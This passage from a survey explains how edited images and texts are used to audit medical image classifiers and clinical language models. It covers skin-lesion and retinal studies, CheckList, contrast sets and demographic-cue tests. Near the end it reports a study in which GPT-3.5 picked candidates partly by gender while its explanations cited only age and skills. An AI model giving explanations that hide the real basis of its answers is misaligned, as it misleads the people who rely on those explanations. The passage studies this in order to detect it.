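If the target score is 0.9, an actual score of 0.6 gives a loss of about 0.23, and 0.85 gives about 0.01. The classifier loss therefore forces the generator to change something, while the last two losses penalize needless changes. None of the losses specifies which feature to change, so the generator must learn one that moves the score.

Singla and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. As the requested score rose, the hearts in the generated images grew, although nobody had told the generator that heart size mattered. This is a good check, because size defines the condition. But the images were only 128 pixels wide and lost fine detail, including the shape of the collarbones. A generated X-ray was closer to its own original than to altered versions of other X-rays only 27.9% of the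 time, compared with 88.0% for faces altered to smile more or less. (The researchers compared the encoder's lists of numbers, not the pixels.)

*DISSECT* (2021) objects instead that the method finds only one way to reverse each prediction. A classifier may have several reasons for an answer, and a single series of images can't show them separately.

### Changing one cue at a time

StylEx, the method in *Explaining in Style* (2021), separates the reasons for a classifier's decision. It builds on StyleGAN2, an image generator controlled by many numbers called style coordinates. A single coordinate often controls one visible feature, such as the size of a cat's pupils. But StyleGAN2 normally trains without a classifier, so it may not learn to draw the details that a given classifier uses.

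StylEx therefore includes the classifier C in the training. An encoder and generator produce a copy of each image, x′ = G(E(x), C(x)), and the total loss is

L = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls

L_adv is an adversarial loss like the one above, and L_reg is a standard StyleGAN2 term that keeps the generator's behaviour smooth. The other two terms are

L_rec = ‖x′ − x‖₁ + LPIPS(x, x′) + ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖₁

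L_cls = D_KL(C(x′) ‖ C(x))

L_rec makes the copy resemble the original in its pixels, in its encoding and on LPIPS, a learned measure of visual similarity. L_cls makes the copy get the same classifier score as the original. If the copy of a retinal image left out a small lesion that the classifier relied on, its score would change, so the generator has to learn to draw the lesion.

Singla and colleagues train their generator to reach a new score, whereas StylEx trains its generator only to copy images faithfully. The search for influential features comes afterwards:

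1. The software raises and lowers each style coordinate in a set of images and records how the classifier's output changes.
2. It selects the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect. It ignores any coordinate that has the same effect whether raised or lowered.
3. It removes the images in which this change had a large effect, since they now have an explanation.
4. It repeats the search on the remaining images until none are left or the list of coordinates is long enough.

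Including the classifier in the generator's training matters most when the relevant signs are small. For a classifier that detects diabetic swelling in the retina, changing up to ten coordinates reversed the prediction for all 1,000 test images when the generator was trained with the classifier. When the generator was trained without it, the changes reversed no predictions, because that generator produced only healthy retinas. For a classifier of people's apparent age, edits with the two generators reversed similar shares of predictions, 93.9% and 93.0%.

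A short list of coordinates can still be incomplete. For a classifier of cats and dogs, changing ten coordinates reversed only 25% of predictions, while changing 40 reversed 94%. Searching through the coordinates also takes time. Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues (2022) applied StylEx to chest X-rays with a faster search in *CheXplaining in Style*, and asked radiologists whether the results were clinically relevant.

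### Five skin-lesion classifiers

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough audit of this kind. It examines five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, from harmless lesions that look like it.

| Classifier | Origin |
|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Reproduction of a well-known academic model |
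| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic model, with a later version approved for use in Europe |
| Scanoma | Smartphone app |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) | Smartphone app |
| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller version of the model that won a 2020 competition |

DeGrave and colleagues used two image sets, with 20,260 dermoscopic images from ISIC and 889 ordinary photographs from Fitzpatrick17k. Doctors take dermoscopic images through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. The researchers trained a separate generator for each combination of classifier and image set, ten in all, using an improved version of Singla and colleagues' method. Each generator took between a week and a month to train on one graphics processor.

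DeGrave and colleagues' most important improvement was to the discriminator. In the original method, the discriminator compares a generated image with real images that have the target score. Suppose that images with high melanoma scores often contain a ruler, but the classifier ignores rulers. The generator could then fool the discriminator by adding a ruler to its "malignant" images, and an expert would wrongly conclude that the classifier uses rulers. The new discriminator compares generated images with real images of any score, so adding a ruler no longer helps to fool it. They also reduced the weight of the cycle loss from 100 to 3, a value they chose by eye so that the changes were visible but the images still resembled the originals.

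For each original image, the generator produced one version that the classifier labeled benign and another that it labeled malignant. The experts compared these two versions with each other, not with the original. If a generator slightly blurs everything it produces, the blur appears in both versions, so it does not look like a cue.

Two dermatologists first rejected images with visible flaws. DeGrave and colleagues then kept an original only if its pairs passed for all five classifiers, which left 100 originals from ISIC and 92 from Fitzpatrick17k, or 960 pairs in total. This selection allowed fair comparisons between classifiers but restricted the audit to images that all five generators could alter cleanly.

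The dermatologists then worked independently, without knowing which classifier a pair came from or which version it had classified as malignant. For each pair, they chose the version that looked more like melanoma and listed the differences they noticed. They used their own words for the first 100 pairs. The researchers grouped these descriptions into a list for the remaining pairs, and the dermatologists could still add new terms. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the whole task would have taken each dermatologist roughly 24 hours.

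For each classifier and image set, the frequency of a difference is

frequency = times a dermatologist noted it / (number of pairs × 2)

DeGrave and colleagues counted the two possible directions separately and treated one as predominant if it was more than twice as frequent as the other. The main results were as follows:

| Feature | Version in which it usually appeared |
|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images |
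| More colours in the lesion | Malignant |
| Irregular network of pigment in the lesion | Malignant, for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD on dermoscopic images |
| Darker background skin | Malignant, on ordinary photographs |
| Brown spots on background skin | Depended on the classifier |
| Hair | Benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes malignant on photographs |
| Pinker background skin | Depended on the classifier |
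| More prominent skin grooves | Benign, for Scanoma and ModelDerm |

Dermatologists also use the first three features. A darker lesion was the most frequent difference for every classifier on both image sets, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. ModelDerm's reversed response to dark lesions on dermoscopic images is less surprising because its developers trained it only on ordinary photographs.

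The other features are harder to justify. DeGrave and colleagues found no dermatological literature establishing that dermatologists commonly use features of the surrounding skin, such as brown spots and hair, as signs. These features may still carry medical information, since brown spots can be a sign of sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma, and hair may indicate where on the body a lesion is. The researchers consider the reliance on lighting and colour balance almost certainly undesirable, because these depend on the camera and the room.

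Darker background skin was the second most frequent difference on ordinary photographs. It was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. The classifier may give higher melanoma scores to people with darker skin, or it may respond to dim lighting or camera settings. The generator can darken the skin in either case, so comparing the pairs can't distinguish these explanations. Both are worrying, since cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

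The dermatologists and the classifiers usually agreed about which version looked more malignant. Scanoma agreed most closely with the dermatologists, even though other classifiers were more accurate. So a classifier can respond to edits much as an expert would and still diagnose less accurately than other classifiers. All five classifiers also performed poorly on a third set, of 282 photographs. This set included more varied skin tones and rarer conditions, and it became public only after the researchers had obtained the classifiers.

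DeGrave and colleagues also used the pairs to examine individual errors. Scanoma classified one harmless lesion as malignant partly because of its dark, irregular pigment, and the dermatologists said they would have ordered a biopsy. Another false alarm depended partly on a lack of prominent grooves in the surrounding skin. Both errors would count the same in an accuracy score, but only the second suggests a fault in what the classifier has learned.

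### Changing the colour of 20,260 images

The pairs suggested that a pink tint pushed DeepDerm towards benign and Scanoma towards malignant. But the same pairs also differed in other ways, so DeGrave and colleagues tested the tint directly. They converted every ISIC image to a colour system called CIELUV, which describes a colour by its lightness and two coordinates, u\* and v\*. They then shifted the coordinates of every pixel:

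(u\*, v\*) → (u\* + 20 cos θ, v\* + 20 sin θ)

Varying the angle θ around the circle makes an image pinker, greener or bluer. The researchers chose the distance of 20 by eye, to make the shift visible but plausible. They then converted the images back and ran all five classifiers again.

The classifiers' outputs changed in the directions that the generated pairs had suggested. DeepDerm gave pinker images more benign predictions, and Scanoma gave them more malignant ones. The largest change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output.

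The colour test is much stronger evidence about colour than the generated pairs alone. It uses a formula instead of a generator, so it changes colour without redrawing the hair, spots or pigment. A generator trained against a classifier may also add changes too faint to see, much like an adversarial example, and these could account for part of a shift that an expert attributes to the tint. The test also covers the whole ISIC set instead of 100 selected images, and it doesn't depend on what a dermatologist notices.

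The pairs had suggested that the tint would shift the outputs of DeepDerm and Scanoma in opposite directions, and it did. If any unusual tint simply made classifiers more likely to call a lesion malignant, both outputs should have shifted in the same direction.

The test changes the colour of the lesion along with the background, so it shows reliance on the colour of the image as a whole. DeGrave and colleagues interpret the result this way because the pinkness in the generated pairs often covered the whole image, as a change in lighting would. They could not run similar tests for most of the other features, because existing methods couldn't reliably add or remove a feature such as a pigment network without altering anything else. The findings about hair, grooves and brown spots therefore still depend on the generated pairs.

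The two experiments also show why the frequency with which dermatologists note a feature is a poor measure of how strongly it affects a classifier. They noted a difference in pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of its pairs when counting only the more common direction, yet the colour shift had the largest effect on DeepDerm. The frequency depends partly on how many images a feature applies to, what the generator tends to change and how easily a dermatologist can see the change. It could even be low for a very sensitive classifier, because the generator would need only a slight tint, which dermatologists might miss, to reverse the classification. The sizes of the colour effects are also hard to compare, since the five classifiers don't necessarily use their score ranges in the same way.

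### Eight predictions from eyes and chests

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) used StylEx to study a wider range of classifiers, including some that predicted things doctors don't normally try to judge from such images.

| Image | Prediction | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the outside of the eye | Cataract | 0.873 |
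| Photograph of the outside of the eye | Low haemoglobin | 0.791 |
| Photograph of the outside of the eye | Poorly controlled blood sugar | 0.702 |
| Photograph of the retina | Sex | 0.939 |
| Photograph of the retina | High blood pressure | 0.778 |
| Photograph of the retina | Smoking | 0.708 |
| Chest X-ray | Any abnormality | 0.969 |
| Chest X-ray | Recorded race (Black or not) | 0.961 |

Lang and colleagues wanted classifiers with an AUC of roughly 0.8 or higher, so there would be something real to explain. The classifiers for blood sugar and smoking have AUCs well below that, so there is less reason to trust the cues they use as signs of the condition.

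The software ranked style coordinates by how often changing them moved the classifier's output by more than 0.15. It discarded coordinates that raised the output for some images and lowered it for others, because they might have been producing unrealistic images. This filter is sensible, but it could also remove a real shortcut that has opposite effects in different images.

A panel then examined animations and pairs of images in which one coordinate changed. It included machine-learning engineers, social scientists and a clinician, who was an ophthalmologist for the eye images and a radiologist for the chest images. The clinician described what had changed, and the whole panel discussed why it might help the classifier. Unlike the two dermatologists, who worked separately and blind, the panel worked towards a consensus. This helped the panel gather possible explanations but gave less protection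 against one member's mistaken reading.

The following table gives some of the results:

| Change in the image | Prediction it made more likely | The panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Spoke-like marks in the lens | Cataract | Known sign |
| Wider retinal veins | Smoker | Known association |
| Larger left ventricle | Abnormal chest X-ray | Known sign |
| Thicker eyeliner | Low haemoglobin | Probable confounder |
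| Lower collarbones relative to the lungs | Black | Probable confounder |
| Paler edge of the eyelid | Poorly controlled blood sugar | Possible unrecognised sign |

The known signs are a check on the method. The software had no list of cataract symptoms, yet it found the marks that an ophthalmologist would look for. It also found associations that are not used to define the label, such as the link between smoking and the width of retinal veins, which earlier research had already reported.

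### When an unexpected cue may be a discovery

Thicker eyeliner does not lower haemoglobin, but low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, who are also more likely to wear eyeliner. Lang and colleagues had also trained the classifier to predict sex, and adding eyeliner raised its score for female. This supports the panel's view that the classifier was using make-up as a clue to who the patient was. They recommended correcting the problem before anyone considered using such a model.

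A domain expectation would have given the right answer here, since any doctor would expect eyeliner to have no effect. The pale eyelid is harder to judge. A doctor might not expect it to indicate high blood sugar, but the panel noted that disease of the oil glands along the eyelid is more common in people with diabetes. The classifier could have found a subtle sign of this disease, or it could be responding to medication, irritants or make-up, which the panel also listed as possibilities. Researchers could investigate by examining the glands directly in patients whose blood sugar they had measured. Further edits to the same photographs would show how the classifier responds to pale eyelids, but not why people with high blood sugar have them.

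Sometimes a cue is linked to the condition as expected, but the classifier uses it in the opposite direction. A thicker corneal arcus, a ring around the iris that becomes more common with age, made the classifier less likely to predict poorly controlled blood sugar. The panel had expected it to make that prediction more likely, because the blood-sugar measure tends to rise with age. They suggested that this happened because the photographs came from a screening programme that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, which would have left unusually healthy older patients. If so, the classifier had learned a pattern that held among the programme's patients but would not hold in the general population.

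The collarbones were even harder to explain. High collarbones made a prediction of Black race less likely. The panel had expected the opposite, because collarbones tend to appear higher on X-rays taken with a portable machine at a patient's bedside, and Black patients have higher rates of hospitalisation. The panel then noted that, in the training data, White patients made up a larger share of the bedside X-rays than of the standard ones. This could account for the result, but the panel proposed it only after their first explanation had failed. Another idea, based on curvature of the spine, also predicted the wrong direction. A fairly direct test of the bedside explanation would be to train separate classifiers on bedside and standard X-rays, as Lang and colleagues suggest for their abnormality classifier.

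An audit's findings also depend heavily on its generator. Singla and colleagues' generator did not preserve the shape of the collarbones, so an audit that used it could easily have missed their position as a cue.

Even the description of a change can be unreliable. Lang and colleagues report that the exposure of a chest X-ray affected predictions of abnormality. In their paper's summary, underexposure made a prediction of abnormality more likely, but in the detailed results, overexposure did. The panel's explanation is that bedside X-rays vary more in quality and come from sicker patients. This would fit either result, so whichever is correct gives the explanation little support.

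The panel was especially cautious about race. The classifier was more likely to predict Black race when bones were more visible, which might reflect differences in bone density. Lang and colleagues stress that race is a social category and that environment or nutrition could produce such a difference. They also do not claim that any of these cues causes or results from the condition.

### More realistic images of the retina

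Diffusion models can now edit medical images in ways that specialists struggle to detect. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko et al., 2025) altered photographs of the retina to add or remove signs of diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes.

The diffusion model was trained without a classifier. The software edits a retinal photograph by adding noise and then removing it, as RadEdit does. At each step of removing the noise, the diffusion model makes the image look more like a real retina, the classifier's gradient moves it towards the desired diagnosis, and a penalty keeps it close to the original. Because the classifier is used only at this stage, one diffusion model could in principle serve several classifiers, whereas DeGrave and colleagues had to train a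 new generator for each.

When Ilanchezian and colleagues used only the classifier's own gradient to add disease to images of healthy retinas, the changes were often barely visible. They therefore trained a second classifier to resist adversarial attacks, and its gradients produced clear, realistic lesions. But this robust classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on healthy and diseased images) was 74.4%, compared with 80.7% for the ordinary classifier. The final method adjusts the robust classifier's gradient until it points in roughly the same direction as the ordinary one's.

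This produces better pictures but complicates an audit, because some of what a viewer sees comes from the robust classifier, which may use different features from the one being audited. The researchers mainly propose using the images to teach and to explain disease to patients, where this matters less.

To test realism, six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers viewed sets of three images, two real and one generated by a diffusion model, and tried to pick the generated one. They were right 36.3% of the time, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. When the generated image came from an older method that altered the photograph without a diffusion model, the ophthalmologists identified it 90.4% of the time and the AI researchers 80.6%. The diffusion model's images were less convincing for cross-sectional scans of the retina, where experts could identify them more often than chance.

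In a second test, five ophthalmologists judged from images whether retinas showed disease that needed a referral. They answered correctly for 81% of real images and 78% of generated ones. This suggests that the added and removed signs made medical sense, but the test included only 20 images of each kind. The 95% interval for the odds of a correct answer on a generated image runs from 0.41 to 1.65 times the odds on a real one, so a substantial difference is possible. The researchers also chose generated images that more than five participants in the first test had mistaken for real, so the result applies to the most convincing ones.

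Neither test required the ophthalmologists to identify what had changed, and a realistic image may contain changes that do not affect the classifier's prediction. A strong penalty preserved the blood vessels but left traces of lesions when the software edited a diseased retina to look healthy, while a weak penalty removed the lesions but also altered the vessels. An expert who saw both changes could not tell from the image alone which one had changed the prediction.

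### Changes that experts cannot name

All of these audits depend on someone seeing and describing the change. Lang and colleagues found some coordinates that reliably affected a classifier but that their experts could not describe or explain, even when animations made the change easy to see. DeGrave and colleagues let the dermatologists use their own words instead of terms from a fixed list, but they acknowledge that people may still miss patterns that only the classifier uses.

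Singla and colleagues measured this problem with a deliberately biased classifier, trained to recognise smiles on data in which every smiling face was male. They then generated faces with higher and lower scores, and online workers judged, for 200 sets of these faces, whether only the smile changed or the gender did too. The majority noticed a change of gender in 12.5% of the sets. Many of the faces did not change gender clearly, so the low figure was not simply due to careless workers.

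A separate classifier that recognised gender made the bias much easier to detect. When the generator removed smiles for the biased classifier, 35% of the faces changed gender, compared with 8% for a classifier trained on balanced data. Counting changes across many images can reveal a tendency that is hard to see in any single pair. But it works only for features someone has thought to measure, so the audit would still miss a cue that nobody suspects or can see.

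## Edited texts in bulk: text classifiers and language models

A program can make the same change to thousands of texts and leave most of them readable. A tester can then measure how often a model violates an expectation, rather than only show that it did so once. Researchers first tested text classifiers this way, and they now test language models that give medical advice.

### From one edit to a failure rate

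Suppose a language model reads patients' messages and decides whether each patient should see a doctor. The tester writes one invariance expectation, that a typing error should not change the decision, and a program adds an error to each of 500 messages. If the decision changes for 40 of them (the numbers are invented), the failure rate p is 40/500, or 8%. With n messages, the usual 95% interval is

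p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.08 ± 1.96√(0.08 × 0.92/500) ≈ 0.08 ± 0.024

or 5.6% to 10.4%. This allows only for chance in which messages the tester drew. It doesn't cover other kinds of message, and it doesn't establish that the typing errors caused the changes.

The formula also assumes that the 500 results are independent. They would not be if the program had made ten versions of each of 50 messages, because a model that fails on one version of a message will probably fail on others. The tester can correct for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions per message and ρ is the correlation between results for the same message. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 5.5. The 500 texts provide about as much information as 91 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 2.4% and 13.6%.

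A classifier that passes every test may still fail on other inputs. If none of 500 messages fails, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.6%, and if none of 12 fails, it could be 22%. *Gender-Attributed Persona Prompts and the Diagnostic Accuracy* used 12 cases for each of two diseases. It reports no reliable effect of a persona's gender on the models' diagnoses, but states that it could have missed a small one.

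The tester must also decide how large a change counts as a failure. In CheckList, Ribeiro and colleagues' testing method, a model fails an invariance test only if its predicted class changes and the probability moves by more than 0.1. With two classes, a model whose score for "positive" fell from 0.54 to 0.46 would change its prediction but still pass, because the score moved by only 0.08.

### CheckList

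CheckList arranges tests in a grid, with a row for each ability, such as handling negation or people's names, and a column for each type of test. Besides invariance and directional tests, CheckList includes minimum functionality tests, which are sets of simple sentences with known answers. Testers can generate these sentences from a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", and a language model suggests words for the gaps.

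The following table gives failure rates for five sentiment classifiers from 2019. The last row is a directional test and the others are invariance tests.

| Edit to a tweet | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a random link or user name | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% | 11.4% | 7.4% |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| Change a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
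| Change a person's name | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| Add a negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |

Although BERT and RoBERTa were research models trained to classify sentiment in film reviews, they did better than the three commercial products on almost every test that didn't call for a neutral answer.

Simple sentences exposed faults that did not show up in ordinary test data. BERT correctly classified 91.5% of film-review sentences that contained a negation. But it failed on 84.8% of sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", and the commercial products failed on at least 90%. A reviewer who writes "not" often also expresses the opinion in other words, so a classifier can do well on film-review sentences without handling negation.

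Ribeiro and colleagues also tested a model that answers questions about a short text. When given texts like "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who is a doctor, the model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. When the man was the doctor, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time. The bias reversed for secretaries. Only the names and the job varied, so little else could explain the difference.

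To see whether CheckList helped people who already tested their models thoroughly, the researchers spent about five hours with the Microsoft team behind one of the products. The team thought of roughly 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many bugs it had not known about. In a separate experiment, 18 people with experience of language software each spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions:

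| Help given | Tests written | Cases per test | Serious bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| List of abilities | 10.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| List and templates | 13.5 | 198.0 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came with the list of what to test. Templates multiplied the number of cases by about 40, but people found less than one additional bug each on average, a difference that could easily be chance with six people in each group. Participants wrote only simple sentences with known answers, so the experiment is indirect evidence about editing.

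### Contrast sets

A program can easily make edits that shouldn't change the answer, but edits that should change it are harder to automate because the program would already need to understand the task. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) therefore had researchers, usually the dataset's creators, make such edits by hand. One negative film review became positive after a few changes, such as replacing "gags are copious" with "gags are hilarious". An original text and its edited versions form a contrast set.

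The main measure is consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every version right. A classifier that gave every text the same answer would score zero if the correct answer changed within every set. The table gives results for five of the ten datasets.

| Task | Original texts correct | Edited texts correct | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a film review | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
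| Judge whether an argument supports a claim | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| Judge whether a sentence fits two photographs | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| Decide which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

The film-review figure comes from 488 sets. The model was inconsistent on 22.2% of them, with a 95% interval of 18.5% to 25.9%.

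Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on edits someone else made, to check whether the edited texts were harder. They scored 94.3% on original film reviews and 93.9% on edited ones, so difficulty does not explain the model's drop in accuracy. On a task about what pronouns and similar words refer to, their own accuracy fell from 95.2% to 88.4%, which suggests that difficulty explains part of the model's drop there.

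The last row of the table shows how a contrast set can locate a fault. The "with" phrase belongs to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". Software that always attached the phrase to "talks" would get half of such sentences right but would never be consistent. The tested software came fairly close to this pattern, so it seems to have relied on the words before "with" and largely ignored those after it. The software scored 95.7% on a standard test of sentence structure.

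Most edits took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples. The researchers tried not to look at a model's answers while editing, because that would have steered them towards that model's weaknesses, as happens in a search for adversarial examples. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that passing the test still proves little, since nobody can write every possible edit of a text.

### Changing how a patient writes

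Language models now make decisions that resemble classification, such as whether a patient should see a doctor. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether such decisions depend on how a message is written. They used 61 cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit, after removing conditions that affect only one sex.

The researchers made nine edits to each message. A language model rewrote the text to swap the patient's gender, remove it, make the patient sound uncertain or make the language more colourful. Fixed rules added typing errors, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or put everything in capitals or lower case. Four models then answered the patient's question: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and a medical model called Palmyra-Med. The smaller Llama model, which had also done the rewriting, recorded whether each answer advised the patient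 to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to get a test or other resource.

A language model's advice can vary between runs, so Gourabathina and colleagues also sent the unedited messages again and subtracted the rate at which the advice changed without any edits. The table gives the remaining change in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

| Edit | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or other resource |
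|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Advice to manage at home changed most with every edit. Extra spaces hardly affected how often the advice to see a clinician changed, but the rate of changes from "see a clinician" to "don't" rose by about 4 points. Overall accuracy stayed about the same while wrongful reductions in care became more common, so an accuracy score would not have revealed the problem.

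In a separate test, the models had to name the disease in 1,333 written cases. Each type of edit, including swapped gender, typing errors and capital letters, lowered their accuracy by 5.2 to 9.1 points. The similar drops across such different edits suggest that the models are sensitive to edits in general more than to any one feature.

### Comparing models with physicians

Some of these edits arguably should change the advice. A doctor might reasonably take a patient's pain more seriously if she writes that her arms "really" hurt. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Sense and Sensitivity* by giving edited cases to ten physicians as well as five models. The edits covered gender and tone, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. They counted the majority answer of three physicians on the unedited case as correct.

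On unedited cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and individual physicians 90.5%. The most useful comparison is limited to cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same after the edit:

| | Average change in accuracy after an edit (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

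The physicians' figure was bound to be small because the researchers kept only cases where the physicians' majority judgement had not changed, so the models' figures are more informative. Qwen2.5-32B was nearly as accurate as the physicians on unedited cases but lost 13 points on the edited ones. MedGemma-27B was the most stable model but also the least accurate on unedited cases (74.2%), so stability alone is a poor reason to choose a model.

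The paper also reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 points when the language became more colourful. That figure is less reliable, because the researchers changed the tone of only two of the four collections of cases but compared the results with unedited cases from all four. The difference in cases may explain some of the fall.

The two studies found errors in opposite directions. In the 2025 study, edits tended to reduce the care recommended, whereas in the 2026 study most models recommended too much care and edits often increased that tendency. The studies used different models, and the task also differed because the later models answered the yes-or-no questions directly. It is too early to predict from either study which way a new model will err.

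### Newer models and an almost constant answer

In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026) tested three more recent systems in March 2026: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model received 705 dental X-rays with the same description of a 42-year-old patient. They changed only the patient's stated race and sex. Ten versions combined five racial or ethnic labels with two sexes. Two more versions served as controls, one with "Not stated" in the race and sex fields and one without those fields.

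Adding the labels changed GPT-5.4's treatment plan in 9.0% of comparisons, Gemini's in 4.0% and Claude's in 2.0%. But the two controls also differed from each other, although neither contained any information about race or sex. Dividing the published counts by all 705 images allows a comparison:

| Model and output | Changed by removing the empty fields | Changed by adding race and sex |
|---|---|---|
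| GPT-5.4, invasiveness of treatment | 11.1% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.4, stated confidence | 52.3% | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prognosis | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, invasiveness of treatment | 5.2% | 3.8% |

Deleting two empty fields therefore changed the answers about as often as filling them in, so the overall rate of change is poor evidence that the models respond to race or sex. Comparing the labels with each other is a better test, since every labelled prompt has the same form. Saravi and colleagues found systematic but tiny differences between labels. The largest difference in invasiveness was for GPT-5.4, whose recommended treatments were 0.05 points more invasive for Hispanic patients than for White patients on a scale from 1 to 5.

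Another, less reassuring explanation for the low rates of change is that if a model gives nearly the same answer to every X-ray, that answer will rarely change when the patient's race does. With "Not stated" in the fields, GPT-5.4 gave an impacted tooth as the main diagnosis for 83.8% of the images, but experts had marked one in only 36.0%. Claude recommended root canal or similar treatment for 97.3%. Before interpreting a low failure rate, a tester should check that the model responds to edits that ought to matter, as a contrast set does.

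### Separating the edit from ordinary variation

Saravi and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero but ran each version only once. They therefore could not tell how often an identical prompt would have produced a different answer, and commercial models may still vary at that setting. In the invented example with typing errors, suppose that sending the 500 unedited messages again changes 25 decisions, or 5%. The estimated effect of the errors is then 8% − 5% = 3 percentage points. If the two rates are treated as independent, the interval is

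0.03 ± 1.96√(0.08 × 0.92/500 + 0.05 × 0.95/500) ≈ 0.03 ± 0.030

which runs from about zero to 6 points. What looked like a clear failure rate of 8% is only weak evidence that typing errors matter.

Subtraction can also hide a real effect. Let a be the probability that the model advises a visit before the edit, and b the probability after it. The chance that two answers differ is

a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

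If a is 0.5, this is 0.5 whatever the value of b. So when the model is evenly split on a message, an edit could make it advise a visit every time without adding to the net rate of change. Counting the two directions separately would reveal the effect, because changes from "visit" to "no visit" would disappear. Running each version many times and comparing a with b is better still, but takes more computation.

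The earlier conversation can also affect how a model responds to an edit. *Same Facts, Different Updates* adds a sentence to a medical case and tests models with and without showing them their previous answer. Entering the original and edited messages in the same chat is therefore a different test from starting a new chat for each.

### Who decides what is irrelevant

An invariance test depends on someone's judgement that a detail should not matter. *Robust or Suggestible?* treats housing, insurance and education as clinically irrelevant to predictions about drug side effects. That is defensible for a drug's chemistry, but a patient without stable housing may have nowhere cool to store insulin. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) edits emergency cases by adding one phrase at a time, such as a note that the patient needs an interpreter.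 The symptoms and vital signs stay the same, but a nurse might trust a history less if the patient had struggled to give it.

Gender is harder to swap because the change can alter the correct answer. Both studies of patients' messages removed cases that concerned one sex, and the later one did so by searching for words such as "pregnancy" and "ovary". But a message from a 28-year-old woman with sudden abdominal pain may contain none of these words. A doctor would still want to rule out a pregnancy outside the womb, but not if the patient were a man, so a model that gave the same answer after the swap would be wrong. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* used short texts partly because longer ones are more likely to mention experiences, such as domestic violence, that would not transfer directly to the other gender.

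Using physicians' behaviour as the standard avoids relying on one tester's opinion, but it also includes physicians' mistakes. If physicians take women's pain less seriously than men's, a model that does the same will seem to meet the standard. The standard therefore works best for tone and formatting, where shared prejudice is less likely, and worst for gender and race, where testers need medical evidence that the detail affects the outcome.

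### Testing the reasons a model gives

Language models can explain their answers, which gives testers another kind of expectation to check. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) edited questions to check whether the reasons a model states are the ones that affect its answer. This test compares the model's behaviour with its own explanation, so no one has to decide what should affect the answer.

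When asked which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, GPT-3.5 chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. After the two people's genders were swapped and their ages and skills left unchanged, it chose the woman, now the other candidate, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender.

To measure this in general, a second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and rewrites the question with each concept changed or removed. The causal effect of a concept is the average difference between the model's answers before and after the edits:

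CE = average of D_KL(answers to the edited question ‖ answers to the original)

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which image audits also use to compare a classifier's scores. The stated effect, EE, is the share of explanations that present the concept as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between CE and EE across the concepts in a question. It is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and negative if the model tends to cite the concepts that matter least.

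One question described a rich man checking an oven and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, then asked who was "generally incompetent". The results for GPT-4o were:

| Concept | Causal effect (CE) | Stated effect (EE) |
|---|---|---|
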